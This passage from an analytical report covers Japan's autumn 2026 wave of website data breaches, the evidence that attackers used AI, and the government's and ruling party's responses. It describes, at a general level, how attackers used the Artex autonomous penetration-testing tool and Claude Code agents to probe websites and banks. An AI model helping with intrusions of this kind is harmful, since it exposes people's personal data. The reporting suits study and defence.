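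Macnica's figures are therefore far lower than the PPC's, but they rise at about the same time. Sejiyama recorded 25 disclosures from 1 to 9 October, a pace that would take the month's total past 70 (News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* (2026)). Macnica's count excludes most of the duplicates in the PPC's reports, so duplication cannot be the main reason for the increase.

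The attacks continued in November. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that MM Research Institute, a private research firm, counted 237 data breaches that month. Of these, 52 were at companies that provide cloud services to other businesses, such as email delivery or customer analysis, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer. On 13 November an attack on one such service, Plaid's KARTE, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each of them had to file its own report, this attack alone would produce more reports than the PPC received between April and mid-October.

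### How the attackers got in

Attackers used to break into Japanese websites mainly to steal credit-card numbers from online shops. The victims in 2026 were much more varied. Sejiyama mentions a library catalogue, a booking system for sightseeing trains, a university's seminar house and a site that handled refunds for theatre tickets. Some attackers took only names and contact details, which are hard to turn into money by themselves. Sejiyama concludes that the attackers were trying almost any site that held personal data and taking whatever they could get.

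There are broadly three ways into a web system. An attacker can use a flaw in software that many sites share, get hold of a password, or find a mistake in how one particular site was built. The third used to be the least common because it takes a lot of work to study each site separately, and what an attacker learns from one may be useless on the next.

In 65 of the 81 incidents disclosed from July to early October, the company's public notice did not explain enough to show which method the attackers used. Of the other 16, nine involved shared software, four involved passwords and three involved mistakes in a site's settings or access controls. The lack of detail made it harder for other companies to know what to check.

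The logs that Sejiyama and colleagues at two other security firms examined showed that the attackers explored whole sites, using them much as a customer would, to find functions that returned too much data or failed to check who was asking. The attackers also studied companies' phone apps for clues about the servers behind them, a method that NICT named on 13 October as one cause of the leaks, and tried weak administrator passwords and known software flaws. When an approach worked, they probably reused it on similar sites.

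Their work was sometimes clumsy. They overloaded systems or set off notifications to customers, which may be one reason so many companies discovered the intrusions.

The specialists had seen no sign that the attackers were using previously unknown flaws in common software, the danger that had worried the government since the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Project YATA-Shield asked operators to prepare for many patches, but a software maker's patch does not fix a mistake in a website that a company built for itself. The company has to find and correct the mistake. The May warning's older advice on access controls was more relevant, but the government had not sent it to most of the companies that lost data.

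### The evidence that attackers used AI

At first, the evidence that the attackers had used AI was the pattern of the attacks. Inoue reported on 8 October that Sejiyama and the other specialists had found no log or trace that proved it. But they thought that people could not realistically examine so many sites by hand, and that the use of AI was harder to deny than to accept. A few days later Sejiyama told the broadcaster TBS that there was "no doubt" AI had been used extensively, and suggested that the attackers were probably using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (News On Japan).

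This argument is reasonable but falls short of proof. Criminals have had programs that scan the internet for known flaws for many years, so the number of sites alone is weak evidence of AI. The stronger evidence is that somebody also looked for mistakes peculiar to each site. A large group of people could have done that too, but AI is the more likely explanation because it makes the search easy enough to be worth doing even for a library catalogue.

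Stronger evidence came from GMO Internet Group's own cybersecurity unit. On 14 October, the unit inferred from victims' logs that AI was probably responsible. Five days later, its investigator Fukumori published *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (福森, 2026). The unit had examined the machines that attacks came from and found Artex, a system that uses AI to carry out penetration tests largely by itself.

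In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and the owner then repairs the weaknesses they find. The same skills and tools work just as well without permission. Artex comes from China, and its developer has said that it was designed to help organisations strengthen their defences, according to Japan Today. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but other people already had copies, and in late November the FBI warned that modified versions and a paid edition were still in use (YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026)). At least one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in.

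The attack machines that Fukumori first examined had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business, and almost nobody outside Japan. The unit then found six more attack servers that used AI and concentrated on Japanese companies. Each server had its own main targets. One was used mainly against insurance and finance, for example, and another against education, gifts and printing. Eight of the companies the unit identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October.

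GMO showed that somebody was using Artex against Japanese companies and that some of the companies under attack lost data, which is much more than anyone had shown before. It is less clear how much of the wave these servers can explain. The post's title attributes many of the attacks to AI, but the PPC received 1,133 reports between 1 September and 16 October, and eight companies are a very small part of that. However, GMO could see only some of the attackers' machines, and not every victim had gone public. Fukumori also treats the eight leaks as the work of one group, which the post does not demonstrate. The post names no companies, and a leak that follows an attack from a server does not quite prove that the data left through that server.

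The unit sells security testing, and its parent company was facing a ransom demand in the same week. The finding could still be right, and GMO passed its information to law enforcement, which could check it. A week later the NCO judged it highly likely that attackers were using AI to investigate and break into targets, and expected more such attacks. The NCO may have relied partly on GMO's evidence, so its judgement should not count as fully independent confirmation.

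GMO's finding that each server concentrated on a few industries also suggests some planning, which complicates Macnica's account of attackers trying sites at random. The two accounts may still be compatible, because companies in the same business often buy similar software, and an attacker who succeeds against one has good reason to try its competitors next.

### The South Korean connection

The US security company CrowdStrike had already found Artex in attacks on South Korean financial firms, which began in late September. The attacker was a Chinese-speaking hacker who also used Claude, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

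CrowdStrike's evidence was unusually direct because the attacker had left folders open on the internet. They contained settings for Artex and records of work done with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) gives a secondhand summary of the findings. Artex relied mainly on a Chinese model, DeepSeek, and at least some of the Claude Code sessions ran on models from Zhipu and xAI. Headlines about "Claude" may therefore refer partly to Anthropic's software and not to its model. The targets in the records, which included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, matched those in earlier news reports.

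This South Korean campaign has caused some confusion about Japan. Martins mentions nine banks hacked with AI as background to a warning from Japan's financial regulator. The claim comes from a Reuters report of 6 October on the South Korean president's remarks about bank hacks, so the nine banks were almost certainly South Korean.

After GMO's announcement, the Spanish news agency EFE reported that the attacks in both countries had used the same Chinese AI (ABC Color's *Los ciberataques en Japón y Corea del Sur emplearon la misma IA* (2026)). The tool was the same, but it is only an inference that one attacker was responsible in both countries. Fukumori argued that the attackers seemed to choose a country and an industry for each campaign and set up separate machines for it, which would fit both cases. But different people can run copies of the same program, and two groups using Artex would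 probably leave similar traces. GMO was still investigating whether the attackers had targets in other countries.

The tool's origin is weak evidence about where the attacks came from, and even weaker evidence about whether any government was involved. In South Korea, investigators also had the hacker's own records. Fukumori's post contains no comparable evidence about the language or identity of whoever attacked the Japanese companies.

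### Criminal groups

Tom Kellermann of TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, gave Anderson and colleagues a different explanation. He said that many of the attacks can be attributed to Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin, which are both known for ransomware. He also suspected that North Korean hackers had helped in some of them. Qilin has called Japan one of the countries with the weakest computer security. That statement shows its interest in Japan but does not link it to any particular attack.

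Kellermann and GMO may be describing different attacks. Macnica excluded ransomware from its count because it seemed to come from other groups, while the NCO found that ransomware attacks were continuing at a high level as leaks from web systems suddenly increased. Criminal gangs could be responsible for much of the ransomware, while other people steal data through websites. The gangs could also be using AI. Anderson and colleagues cite experts who think that AI agents and freely available hacking tools help criminals exploit Japan's outdated systems and overcome the language barrier that once partly protected its companies.

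It remained unclear who carried out the main attacks. The ransomware at IDC Frontier and the $50 million demand on GMO suggest that the attackers wanted money, but many groups fit that description. The theft of licence scans and email addresses does not point to anyone in particular either. Kellermann's attribution is an expert's opinion about the wave of attacks as a whole, and he did not link LockBit or Qilin to any of these companies.

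The government did not claim to know who the attackers were either. On 26 October Takaichi told ministers to work with allies and foreign agencies to identify them, according to the prime minister's office in *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (首相官邸, 2026). Access and neutralisation, however, depends at first more on locating an attack server than on identifying the person using it. By 19 October GMO had found at least seven such servers and shared its information with law enforcement.

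## The government's first response, 1 to 19 October

The government responded to the attacks of early October mainly by issuing advice. New powers under the 2025 Act took effect on 1 October, but they gave officials little authority over the companies that were losing data. Between 7 and 13 October, nine organisations published alerts for businesses. A few regulators did more in their own industries, and the financial regulator's request to banks had the quickest visible effect.

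### From 1 to 9 October

Incident reporting, the public-private council and the power of access and neutralisation all started on 1 October, but most of the companies then losing data had no duties under the Act and no seat on the council. Nearly two weeks later, it was too early to see any concrete effect, according to *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News.

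On 2 October a study group at the communications ministry published proposals on "residential proxies", which are hijacked internet-connected devices in people's homes. Attackers pass their traffic through these devices so that it appears to come from ordinary households. If the homes are in Japan, the last leg of the attack begins and ends inside the country, and the Act's powers to collect communications information do not cover such traffic. The proposals were relevant to the wave of attacks but were not a reaction to it, as the group had been meeting since May.

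The PPC published an alert about large leaks on 7 October, the day ransomware hit IDC Frontier. On 8 October Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for digital transformation and cybersecurity, attended a joint meeting of ministries on the attacks. The same day Takaichi answered questions in a plenary session of the lower house. She acknowledged that the leaks were "making citizens anxious" and promised to analyse information about them promptly and to alert a wide range of businesses. She outlined no specific countermeasures.

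Furukawa told reporters that week that everyone must be vigilant about "protecting your own information yourself", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*. The security news site セキュリティ対策Lab (2026) objected in *政府、相次ぐ不正アクセスで関係省庁会議へ* that individuals could not prevent leaks on this scale, citing Times Car, IDC Frontier and Yakiniku King among its examples. The objection is fair, because a customer can choose a strong password and watch for fraud but has no say in how a car-rental company secures its server or how long it keeps a licence scan.

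The alerts that Takaichi had promised came the next day, Friday 9 October, when six organisations published notices. The LDP cybersecurity headquarters also met that day to question officials, and the second-hand retailer Bookoff announced that details of up to 6.43 million members might have leaked. The NCO's *サイバー対応特設サイト* (2026), a web page that collects the main notices, shows how many bodies were involved:

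| Date | Organisation | Subject of the notice to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | PPC | How to respond to large leaks |
| 8 October | National Police Agency | Cybercrime newsletter, also meant for individuals |
| 9 October | NCO | Protection of personal and sensitive data |
| 9 October | Financial Services Agency | Security and identity checks at financial firms |
| 9 October | Communications ministry | The NCO's advice, passed on |
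| 9 October | Industry ministry | Alert, with a request for information |
| 9 October | IPA | Measures to take promptly |
| 9 October | JPCERT/CC, a private association that helps coordinate responses to incidents | The recent intrusions, with updates as needed |
| 13 October | NICT | Attacks on servers by way of phone apps |

The only October notice from the NCO itself on that page is the one of 9 October.

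### What the NCO asked companies to do

In its alert, the NCO told businesses that handle large amounts of personal data or sensitive information to assume that an attack could come at any time, as Hayashi (林, 2026) reported in *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起*. The NCO said attackers were getting in through flaws in web systems, through suppliers and contractors, and through poor data management, and it grouped its advice under the same three headings.

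For web systems, the NCO recommended that companies patch quickly, stop using products that their makers no longer support, and remove unused systems and functions. It also advised them to test regularly for vulnerabilities, require two-factor authentication, close the accounts of people who have left, and watch for suspicious traffic or unusually heavy access.

The advice on contractors was mostly that a company should know what they do with its data. The company should check the security of contractors and any subcontractors throughout the contract, and the contract should require contractors to report leaks. The company should give contractors only the data they need and make sure they delete it when the work ends.

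Companies were also to find out what data they held, delete what they no longer needed, encrypt the rest and limit who could see it. Those using cloud services were to check whether they had left a database or storage area open to the public.

The NCO told executives that cyberattacks were no longer a matter for the IT department alone, and asked them to provide the money and staff needed. It recommended that companies search their access logs for signs of intrusion, which probably revealed some of that month's leaks. It also asked victims to send technical details of the attack promptly to the NCO or the ministry responsible for their industry.

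### How the alerts reached companies

The NCO published the alert and sent it to ministries, which were to pass it on to local public bodies and private companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The communications ministry did so the same day. A notice on its website summarised what the NCO had asked for and urged businesses to strengthen their security further, Oricon News (2026) reported in *総務省、相次ぐ不正アクセスによる情報漏えいに注意喚起*.

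The October alert was meant for any business with a large store of personal data, a much wider audience than the infrastructure operators the NCO had warned about AI in May.

Messages passed down through ministries work best for companies that a ministry licenses or that belong to an active trade association. A hair salon or small online shop has weaker ties to any ministry, so its owner more likely heard about the alert on the news, if at all. The owner would also have had to work out which of the nine notices to read, because the NCO didn't gather them on one page, marked for businesses or individuals, until 30 October. Four days earlier, Takaichi had told ministers to make clear whom their information was for, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー被害の相談先と注意喚起を1ページに 個人・事業者の別を明示* (2026).

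### Why the government could "only ask"

In anonymous comments to Jiji Press, one official admitted that the government "can only ask" companies to take countermeasures, and a senior official said that attackers had an overwhelming advantage and that new attack tools were appearing faster and faster.

The first official was right about most companies. The 2025 Act does not let the NCO order a retailer to install a patch, close a leaking website or delete old customer records. The Act does not require even core infrastructure operators to reach a given level of protection.

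The Act's other powers were also of little immediate use. The police could disable an attack server only if they could find it, and they did not yet have communications information to help them. Few of the websites and apps that attackers were stealing from would ever be on the equipment register.

The remaining option was to share information. Through the public-private council, the NCO was passing on information about vulnerabilities in certain devices but, according to Tuoi Tre News, nothing more. This helps companies that own those devices, but not a company whose own booking page returns another customer's details to anyone who changes a number in the request.

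To defend against attacks like those, companies needed to know which functions the attackers were trying, what their requests looked like in a log, and which addresses they came from. The victims had that information, but most did not have to give it to the NCO. The alert's request for technical details suggests that the office lacked them, and that Takaichi's promise of prompt analysis depended on voluntary help from companies already in trouble. Most victims' public notices were too vague to provide those details. On 19 October, GMO Internet Group's security unit, rather than the NCO, identified one of the attackers' tools.

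### Whether the advice fitted the attacks

The Jiji report accurately described the NCO's and the industry ministry's alerts as "listing only conventional measures". ScanNetSecurity (2026) reproduced the NCO's measures almost in full in *内閣官房国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい等の事案を踏まえた対応について発表*, and a competent security manager would have known nearly all of them years earlier. The NCO mentioned attackers' use of AI chiefly as a reason for executives to take security seriously.

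The evidence partly supports the conventional advice. Quick patching and two-factor authentication were relevant to 13 of the 16 incidents for which Macnica could tell how the attackers got in. However, the sample is small and may be skewed, because companies more readily blame a well-known software flaw than their own mistakes.

Later findings also support the officials. In a further alert on 5 November, the NCO again urged businesses that handle personal data through websites and apps to carry out basic measures. The government had by then confirmed several cases in which those measures were inadequate, according to a headline that the software engineer Wakasugi quotes in *国家サイバー統括室「個人情報の漏えい等につながる不正アクセスへの対策」* (若杉, 2026). Wakasugi thought the problem was partly that organisations did not know about such measures and partly that they lacked the resolve to carry them out, because the work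 is expensive and never ends.

The October advice was weakest on what seemed new about the attacks, the search for mistakes specific to each site. The NCO recommended regular vulnerability testing, which covers such mistakes in principle, but a routine scan looks for known flaws and can easily miss a page that works as designed and shows one customer another's records. To find that kind of mistake, someone has to log in as a customer and try the page. NICT's alert of 13 October, on attacks that start from phone apps, was more specific.

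The NCO's November alert also said that attackers might have combined several low-risk weaknesses to get in. Companies with more flaws than they can fix usually start with the severe ones, and in May the government had told infrastructure operators to rank their unpatched flaws partly by severity. This approach would give less protection against such attacks, because an attacker with AI can try many combinations of the minor flaws left over. The measures published on 9 October did not address attacks that combine minor flaws.

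One official defended the alert to Jiji Press, saying that issuing alerts was "the quickest way" to respond. An alert does take less time than a law or a budget, and this one came a day after Takaichi's promise. But disclosures of attacks had been rising since July, and Times Car had announced its leak ten days before the alert. The government could have sent much the same text in August or September.

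The measures also take time. A company can switch off an unused login page in an afternoon, but it may need months to replace an unsupported system or renegotiate its contracts. ScanNetSecurity's list has 50 items, from encryption to business continuity planning, in no order of priority. A short list of things to do that weekend would have suited an emergency better. It could have included checking for databases left open to the public, requiring a second proof of identity from administrators and deleting old identity documents. Deletion deserved particular prominence because attackers cannot steal documents a company no longer has, however they get in.

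### Banks and driving licences

The Financial Services Agency had more influence over its industry. Hayashi (林, 2026), in *金融庁、本人確認の「ICチップ一本化」へ早期移行を要請 免許証画像の漏えい相次ぎ*, explains that from 1 April 2027 Japan was already due to abolish identity checks based on images of documents sent over the internet. On 9 October the agency asked financial firms to start reading the chip inside the document as soon as possible instead of waiting for that date. Martins describes this notice as a warning to banks not to accept driving licences from people opening accounts, which is broader than what the agency asked, since its concern was with images sent over the internet.

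Someone with a stolen scan of a driving licence can send it to a bank as their own. The scan lacks the chip's data, so a bank that insists on reading the chip will reject it. Until firms had switched to reading chips, they were to examine images more strictly. The agency also asked them to review the risks from their contractors and their readiness for an incident, according to セキュリティ対策Lab.

Banks responded quickly. By 18 October セキュリティ対策Lab had listed the plans of 11 banks, including MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Japan Post Bank, to move away from licence images. Mizuho, Resona and Aozora were bringing their dates forward. The agency's notice was only a request, like the NCO's, but it came from the banks' supervisor and asked for one definite change that they would have to make within six months anyway. Banks also had their own interest in keeping out fraudsters.

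This made stolen licence scans less useful, though it did not stop anyone from stealing data. It was worth doing after the Times Car leak because nobody could get the scans back. Criminals could still use them against any business outside finance that accepts an image of a licence.

### The privacy regulator

The PPC can compel companies to act, despite the official's remark that the government can only ask. It can demand information, inspect premises, make recommendations and issue orders, and its authority covers car-rental firms and restaurant chains as well as power companies. These powers are mainly useful after a leak, when the PPC has a particular company to investigate.

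Its main difficulty in October was probably the surge in breach reports. Its public response during this period was the general alert of 7 October. On 20 October the LDP urged it to use its powers without hesitation against companies that reported late or played down a large leak, which suggests the party found it too cautious.

### The telecoms study group

On 16 October the communications ministry announced a study group on data protection and security at telecoms companies, in response to a large leak at a carrier. The 2025 Act mainly covers keeping carriers' networks running and does little to protect the customer data they hold. The group will consider technical and organisational safeguards and whether regulation should change, now that AI is more capable and carriers run more of their services as software in the cloud.

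The group first met on 22 October. 日本時事新聞 reported in *自民サイバー戦略本部、高市首相に提言* that the group expects to finish its work around summer 2027. The ministry's older group, which had published the proposals on residential proxies, aims to report by the end of 2026.

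## The ruling party's demands, 9 to 23 October

The LDP cybersecurity headquarters questioned officials on 9 October. On 20 October it adopted its own proposals for responding to the attacks, and on 23 October it delivered them to Takaichi. Its main demand was a Cyber Response Headquarters, led from the prime minister's office, that would drive the work of all the ministries in an emergency.

Masaaki Taira, who chairs the party body, was Japan's first minister for cybersecurity until October 2025, as Kuramae and Ito (蔵前・伊藤, 2026) note in their interview *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（上）*. The Diet passed the 2025 Act while he was in the cabinet.

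### An emergency, or the eve of one

On 9 October Taira said that cybersecurity had entered a new phase and that Japan was now in an emergency. One word he used for the emergency, *yūji*, usually refers to war or a comparable national crisis. Like Furukawa that week, he wanted both the government and the public to be alert, according to 日本時事新聞's *相次ぐ不正アクセスは「有事」* (2026).

The officials at the meeting were more cautious. The NCO told the lawmakers it was not yet clear whether the incidents were connected or whether the attackers had misused AI. It then gave much the same advice as the alert it published that day. The PPC described its work to prevent leaks, and the industry ministry presented a support service for small firms. The party's account of the meeting, published on 14 October, contains no demands.

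The party body met again on 20 October, a day after GMO Internet Group's security unit published findings about Artex that strengthened the evidence on AI. The party put AI at the centre of its proposals, about a week before the NCO judged it highly likely that attackers were using it. GMO's findings may have encouraged the party, though it had probably written most of the text by then.

Taira told the meeting that many people in his constituency were anxious and that the party had put the proposals together in a hurry to reassure them. Other lawmakers wanted small firms to get more help and logins to require a fingerprint or another proof of identity besides a password.

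日本時事新聞 summarised the document, *サイバーセキュリティ対策の抜本的強化に関する提言* (proposals for fundamentally strengthening cybersecurity measures), in detail. In the subtitle, the party placed Japan on the eve of a *yūji*, a weaker claim than Taira made on 9 October. The party still justified the new headquarters by describing the present as a "cyber emergency", although neither phrase has any legal effect.

### Leaks as a security problem

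The party argued that the leaks threatened the foundations of Japan's economic and national security and were not just management failures at individual companies. Attackers were targeting companies with large amounts of personal data, including many outside the sectors in which the law requires a high standard of protection. The party therefore considered it urgent to raise the standard at those companies.

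In its proposals of 14 May, the same party body had treated attacks on ordinary companies mainly as a matter for the economic growth strategy. It now treated them as a national security issue, although the main victims were car-rental customers, diners and online shoppers.

The argument is partly convincing. Nobody had shown that a foreign government was behind the main leaks, and several of the attackers clearly wanted money. But criminals sell stolen data, and a collection of licence scans, addresses and purchase records covering much of the population would be useful to a foreign intelligence service no matter who stole it. No single company can judge or prevent a danger that comes from many leaks combined, which is a good reason for the state to take an interest in companies that the 2025 Act leaves out.

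The attacks had also been increasing before October. Trend Micro counted 607 publicly disclosed incidents in Japan from January to September, compared with 594 in all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Japan's LDP Proposes New Prime Minister's Office-Led Cyber Response Headquarters* (2026). The monthly rate was about a third higher than in 2025.

### The AI saturation attack

In warfare, a saturation attack fires more missiles at once than the defender can shoot down. The party used the term for AI automatically exploiting weaknesses in many systems at once, on a scale defenders cannot handle. It expected such attacks in the near future.

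The reasoning behind this is sound. An attacker can target twice as many companies by running twice as many copies of a program, for little more than the cost of the computing. A defender needs people to read alerts, decide whether to shut down a system, install patches and examine machines after an intrusion. Each team can deal with only so many cases a day, and companies attacked in the same week compete for the same outside specialists. Once cases arrive faster than a team can clear them, an intruder may spend days in a system that somebody would normally have checked within hours.

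The October attacks were a mild version of this. Reports reached the PPC about five times as fast as in September. The autumn attacks make the party's forecast more believable, but they were not a saturation attack, because the attackers did not hit everyone at once and each server GMO found was used mainly against a few industries.

### Why the party wanted zero trust

The party concluded that perimeter defence, and dealing with attacks only after they had done damage, were no longer enough. In perimeter defence, firewalls and VPN gateways check traffic entering a network, but computers inside the network largely accept connections from one another without further checks. An attacker who gets in with a stolen password or through a contractor's connection can then move around fairly freely. AI lets attackers try many more ways in, and they need only one to work.

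The party wanted organisations to adopt zero trust instead, under which a system does not grant a request just because it comes from inside the network. When an employee opens a customer's record, the system checks who the employee is, whether the computer is a known one with up-to-date software, and whether the employee's job requires access to that record. It repeats these checks for each record, and it can block an account that suddenly requests 50,000 records. A thief with one employee's password should be able to reach only what that employee could reach, and only from an approved computer.

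Zero trust is most useful against attacks such as ransomware, which does more damage the further it spreads between machines. It is less clearly useful against the thefts from websites and apps, where attackers often used pages open to any customer. The principle of checking every request would apply to a page that returns other people's data. But most products sold as zero trust control employees' access to company systems, and would not fix a badly written booking page. A large company may also need years to adopt zero trust.

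The party also wanted Japan to build active defences in normal times instead of waiting for attacks. This is the idea behind the 2025 Act, and many of the party's demands concerned it.

### Demands on the government

The party addressed specific demands to 11 ministries and agencies, and a few to the government as a whole. The most important demand was for a new body, provisionally named the Cyber Response Headquarters, with the NCO as its secretariat. If an attack caused serious damage, the headquarters would meet promptly and speed up measures across all the ministries. EconoTimes reports that the party believed the way responsibilities were divided among ministries made coordination harder.

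The party also wanted faster progress under the 2025 Act. It asked the government to build up police and SDF capabilities, use the public-private council and work more closely with allies. Newtalk's *自民黨示警「網路有事前夜」 日本將設緊急指揮中心* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the Sankei newspaper, adds that the party wanted to enlarge the National Police Agency's special cyber investigation unit.

On communications information, the party asked for "steady" implementation but did not ask the cabinet to start before the November 2027 deadline. It also raised the possibility of using data on purely domestic communications if the foreign-linked data proved insufficient. Furukawa said on 10 November that the government was only beginning to consider this.

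The party called the shortage of top specialists a "national Achilles' heel". It wanted to pay "top gun" experts, including ethical hackers from private companies, what they could earn elsewhere. Japanese civil servants' pay depends heavily on grade and length of service, so the party proposed a new pay system and wider use of job-based employment, in which the post determines the salary. These changes would remove an obstacle to hiring, but they would take time to set up and would not increase the number of experts in Japan. If the government hired experts away from security companies during a wave of attacks, fewer would be available to help the victims.

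The party wanted the NCO to have stronger arrangements for directing the first response to a serious incident across the ministries' separate areas of authority. It also asked the office to share more threat information with foreign agencies such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and to establish direct contact with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Direct contact could help because these companies can see some of the misuse of their models, and could warn Japan about it or close the accounts involved. They may also learn early about flaws that their models have found. The party also wanted to use AI to check the government's own systems. Taira told reporters that attackers could use AI to strike cheaply, and that he wanted Japan to have AI that could defend systems by itself as soon as possible.

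However, none of the three companies can switch off a model that an attacker has downloaded from somebody else, and Sejiyama of Macnica suspected that the attackers in Japan had downloaded one this way. Contact with American companies would help more with finding flaws and getting early access to new models than with stopping Artex.

This demand, too, was only partly new. The health ministry's summary of Project YATA-Shield had already listed closer work with large technology companies as its first measure. The October proposals named the companies and asked for a direct line. In a later part of his interview with Kuramae and Ito, published on 7 November, Taira said the government could now work closely with US frontier AI companies if something happened.

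The party also called for strict audits of the Japanese and foreign companies that supply the government's shared cloud and for an early move to encryption that quantum computers could not easily break. It asked the Digital Agency to consider making My Number identity cards compulsory, as a safer way to prove identity.

### Demands concerning companies and their customers

The party called cybersecurity management's most important issue and, like the NCO in its alert of 9 October, told executives that it was not a job for the IT department. It asked the government to press listed companies and others to prepare in normal times. It also wanted security information included in annual securities reports, which would give investors some way to check whether executives had acted.

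For small firms, the party asked the industry ministry to expand subsidies for the Cybersecurity Otasuke-tai ("helper squad"), a service that officials had presented on 9 October. It combines monitoring, emergency visits and insurance in one cheap package. Forty-seven providers offer it, and firms had used it about 10,900 times by March 2026. Japan has more than three million small and medium-sized firms, so the service had reached only a small fraction of them. In October IPA also started a trial in which 15 providers support small firms free for a year.

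A larger subsidy would help a small manufacturer that has its own network, but it would do less for the shops and salons whose customer data attackers took from Shopserve and PeakManager.

The party wanted the PPC to use its existing powers more firmly against companies that were late to make their first report of a large leak or played down its seriousness. This was one of the few demands that the government could carry out immediately and applied to almost every company that lost data.

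But the PPC would have to distinguish companies that hide the size of a leak from those that do not yet know it. Companies that reported in early October without a number were doing what the privacy law is supposed to encourage. If the PPC punished every early figure that turned out too low, companies would have a reason to wait until they were sure, and their customers would hear about the leak later.

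The party also asked the PPC to draw up basic rules for each industry on how long companies may keep the images they collect to check identity. These rules would turn the NCO's general advice on deleting old data into definite time limits that customers and regulators could hold companies to. This demand fitted the autumn's attacks better than any of the others, though its effect would depend on whether the rules were binding.

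In a smaller proposal, the party asked the NCO to work with the PPC and industry to find a safe way for companies to contact people affected by a leak. Companies have to contact these people, but criminals can send similar messages to trick them into giving away passwords. Such messages look more normal as leaks become more common.

### The communications minister's answers

Hisayuki Fujii, the communications minister, answered the five requests to his ministry at a press conference on 23 October, the day Takaichi received the proposals. He called all five extremely important.

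| The party's request | Fujii's answer | Stage on 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security at telecoms carriers | The study group on data protection at carriers will consider safeguards and regulation | Under study; report due around summer 2027 |
| Research and development at NICT | The ministry will seek the money in the budget for fiscal 2027 | Budget request |
| Stopping attackers from using other people's devices as stepping stones | The older study group on cyberattacks will consider measures | Under study; report due by the end of 2026 |
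| Security at local governments, with state support | The ministry will again ask them to deal thoroughly with vulnerabilities, and will give information and support for AI-based testing | Promised |
| Faster adoption of quantum encryption | The ministry will seek money for a test network linking Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka | Budget request |

Most of what the party asked for was already under way. Both study groups existed before the party adopted its proposals. Japanese ministries normally submit their budget requests by the end of August, so the money was probably in the ministry's request before the party asked for it. Fiscal 2027 begins in April 2027, and the Diet has to approve the spending first. The party and the ministry may have known each other's plans, as with Project YATA-Shield in May, so the table shows their agreement more than the party's influence.

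The party's demands for local governments came closest to something new. It wanted them to identify all their websites and online systems, including those run by contractors, and to consider taking a service offline until they had dealt with its flaws. The party therefore leaned towards suspending services, a choice that the government's May warning had left to infrastructure operators. Fujii's reported answer covers vulnerabilities and testing but not suspension.

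The quantum request involves the most money. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys as signals of light, and anyone who intercepts them leaves detectable traces. The party wanted it as a second layer of protection, on top of encryption based on mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers to solve. The ministry requested ¥28.8 billion for quantum communications, up from ¥2.2 billion in the initial budget for fiscal 2026. Of this, ¥15 billion is for trials of a wide-area network. Quantum encryption would not have prevented any of the methods that Macnica identified in the autumn's attacks, though it may be a sensible long-term investment.

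Fujii added another study on 10 November, on how carriers could restrict access to stop cyberattacks without violating the secrecy of communications.

### What a new headquarters could do

Japan already had two bodies with similar tasks, the NCO and the prime minister's Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters. In their outline of the 2025 bills, officials had planned the NCO as a coordinator for the whole government.

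A headquarters under the prime minister would have more political weight than the NCO. The NCO can ask a ministry for information about an attack on a company that the ministry supervises, but it may have to negotiate if the ministry is slow or protective. The prime minister can settle such a dispute in one meeting. She can also press the finance minister for money and decide who looks after an industry that no ministry regards as its own, which could matter because personal-data leaks affect so many industries.

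The existing Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters has the same standing as the body the party proposed, but a different job. At its July meeting it adopted plans and standards rather than managing an attack. The party's version would meet quickly after an incident. That would be a useful change, although Takaichi could presumably have convened the existing body in early October for the same purpose.

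日本時事新聞, which supports a new headquarters, argues that if each ministry looks after only its own industries, the government will fall behind attackers who use AI to strike everywhere at once. This is a good argument for stronger central coordination, but a headquarters would not fix the main weakness of October. The government could still only ask most companies to share information or repair their websites, and it would need a law to require them to do so.

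With the NCO as secretariat, its staff would prepare papers for ministers during an attack, when the same officials would be busiest analysing it. Without more staff, frequent meetings could slow the response.

Late on 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released a fix for a serious flaw. By Fujii's press conference on 23 October, the NCO and several ministries were urging organisations to install it, and the communications ministry had notified local governments and the infrastructure operators it supervises in telecoms, broadcasting and post. Officials did this in under two days using existing arrangements, without a new headquarters. They had difficulty reaching businesses with no close ties to a ministry, but a headquarters would have had to use the same channels.

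It is also unclear when the headquarters would have met that autumn. The party wanted a meeting after "serious" damage, which suits an attack that cuts off the power, but the leaks had been increasing since July and few interrupted a service people depend on. A fixed trigger, such as a set number of reports to the PPC in a week, would have been more useful than a general promise to meet promptly.

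The party also asked for the NCO to direct the first response across ministries. This request drew less notice but might achieve more, because the NCO could then act in the first hours, before ministers had gathered. But ministries would have to give up some control over their own industries, and they might resist that more than they would resist another committee.

### The prime minister's reply

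Taira delivered the proposals at the prime minister's office with two other senior members of the party body, Keitaro Ohno and Takuro Komori. The office's notice recorded only that Takaichi had received them and, according to 日本時事新聞, did not give her response on the headquarters or compulsory identity cards.

According to Newtalk's translation of Sankei's report, she said at the meeting that the attacks were getting worse in both nature and number, and acknowledged the public's growing anxiety. She promised to make the necessary arrangements under her office's leadership, speed up the ministries' response, and work on using the new power to disable attack servers.

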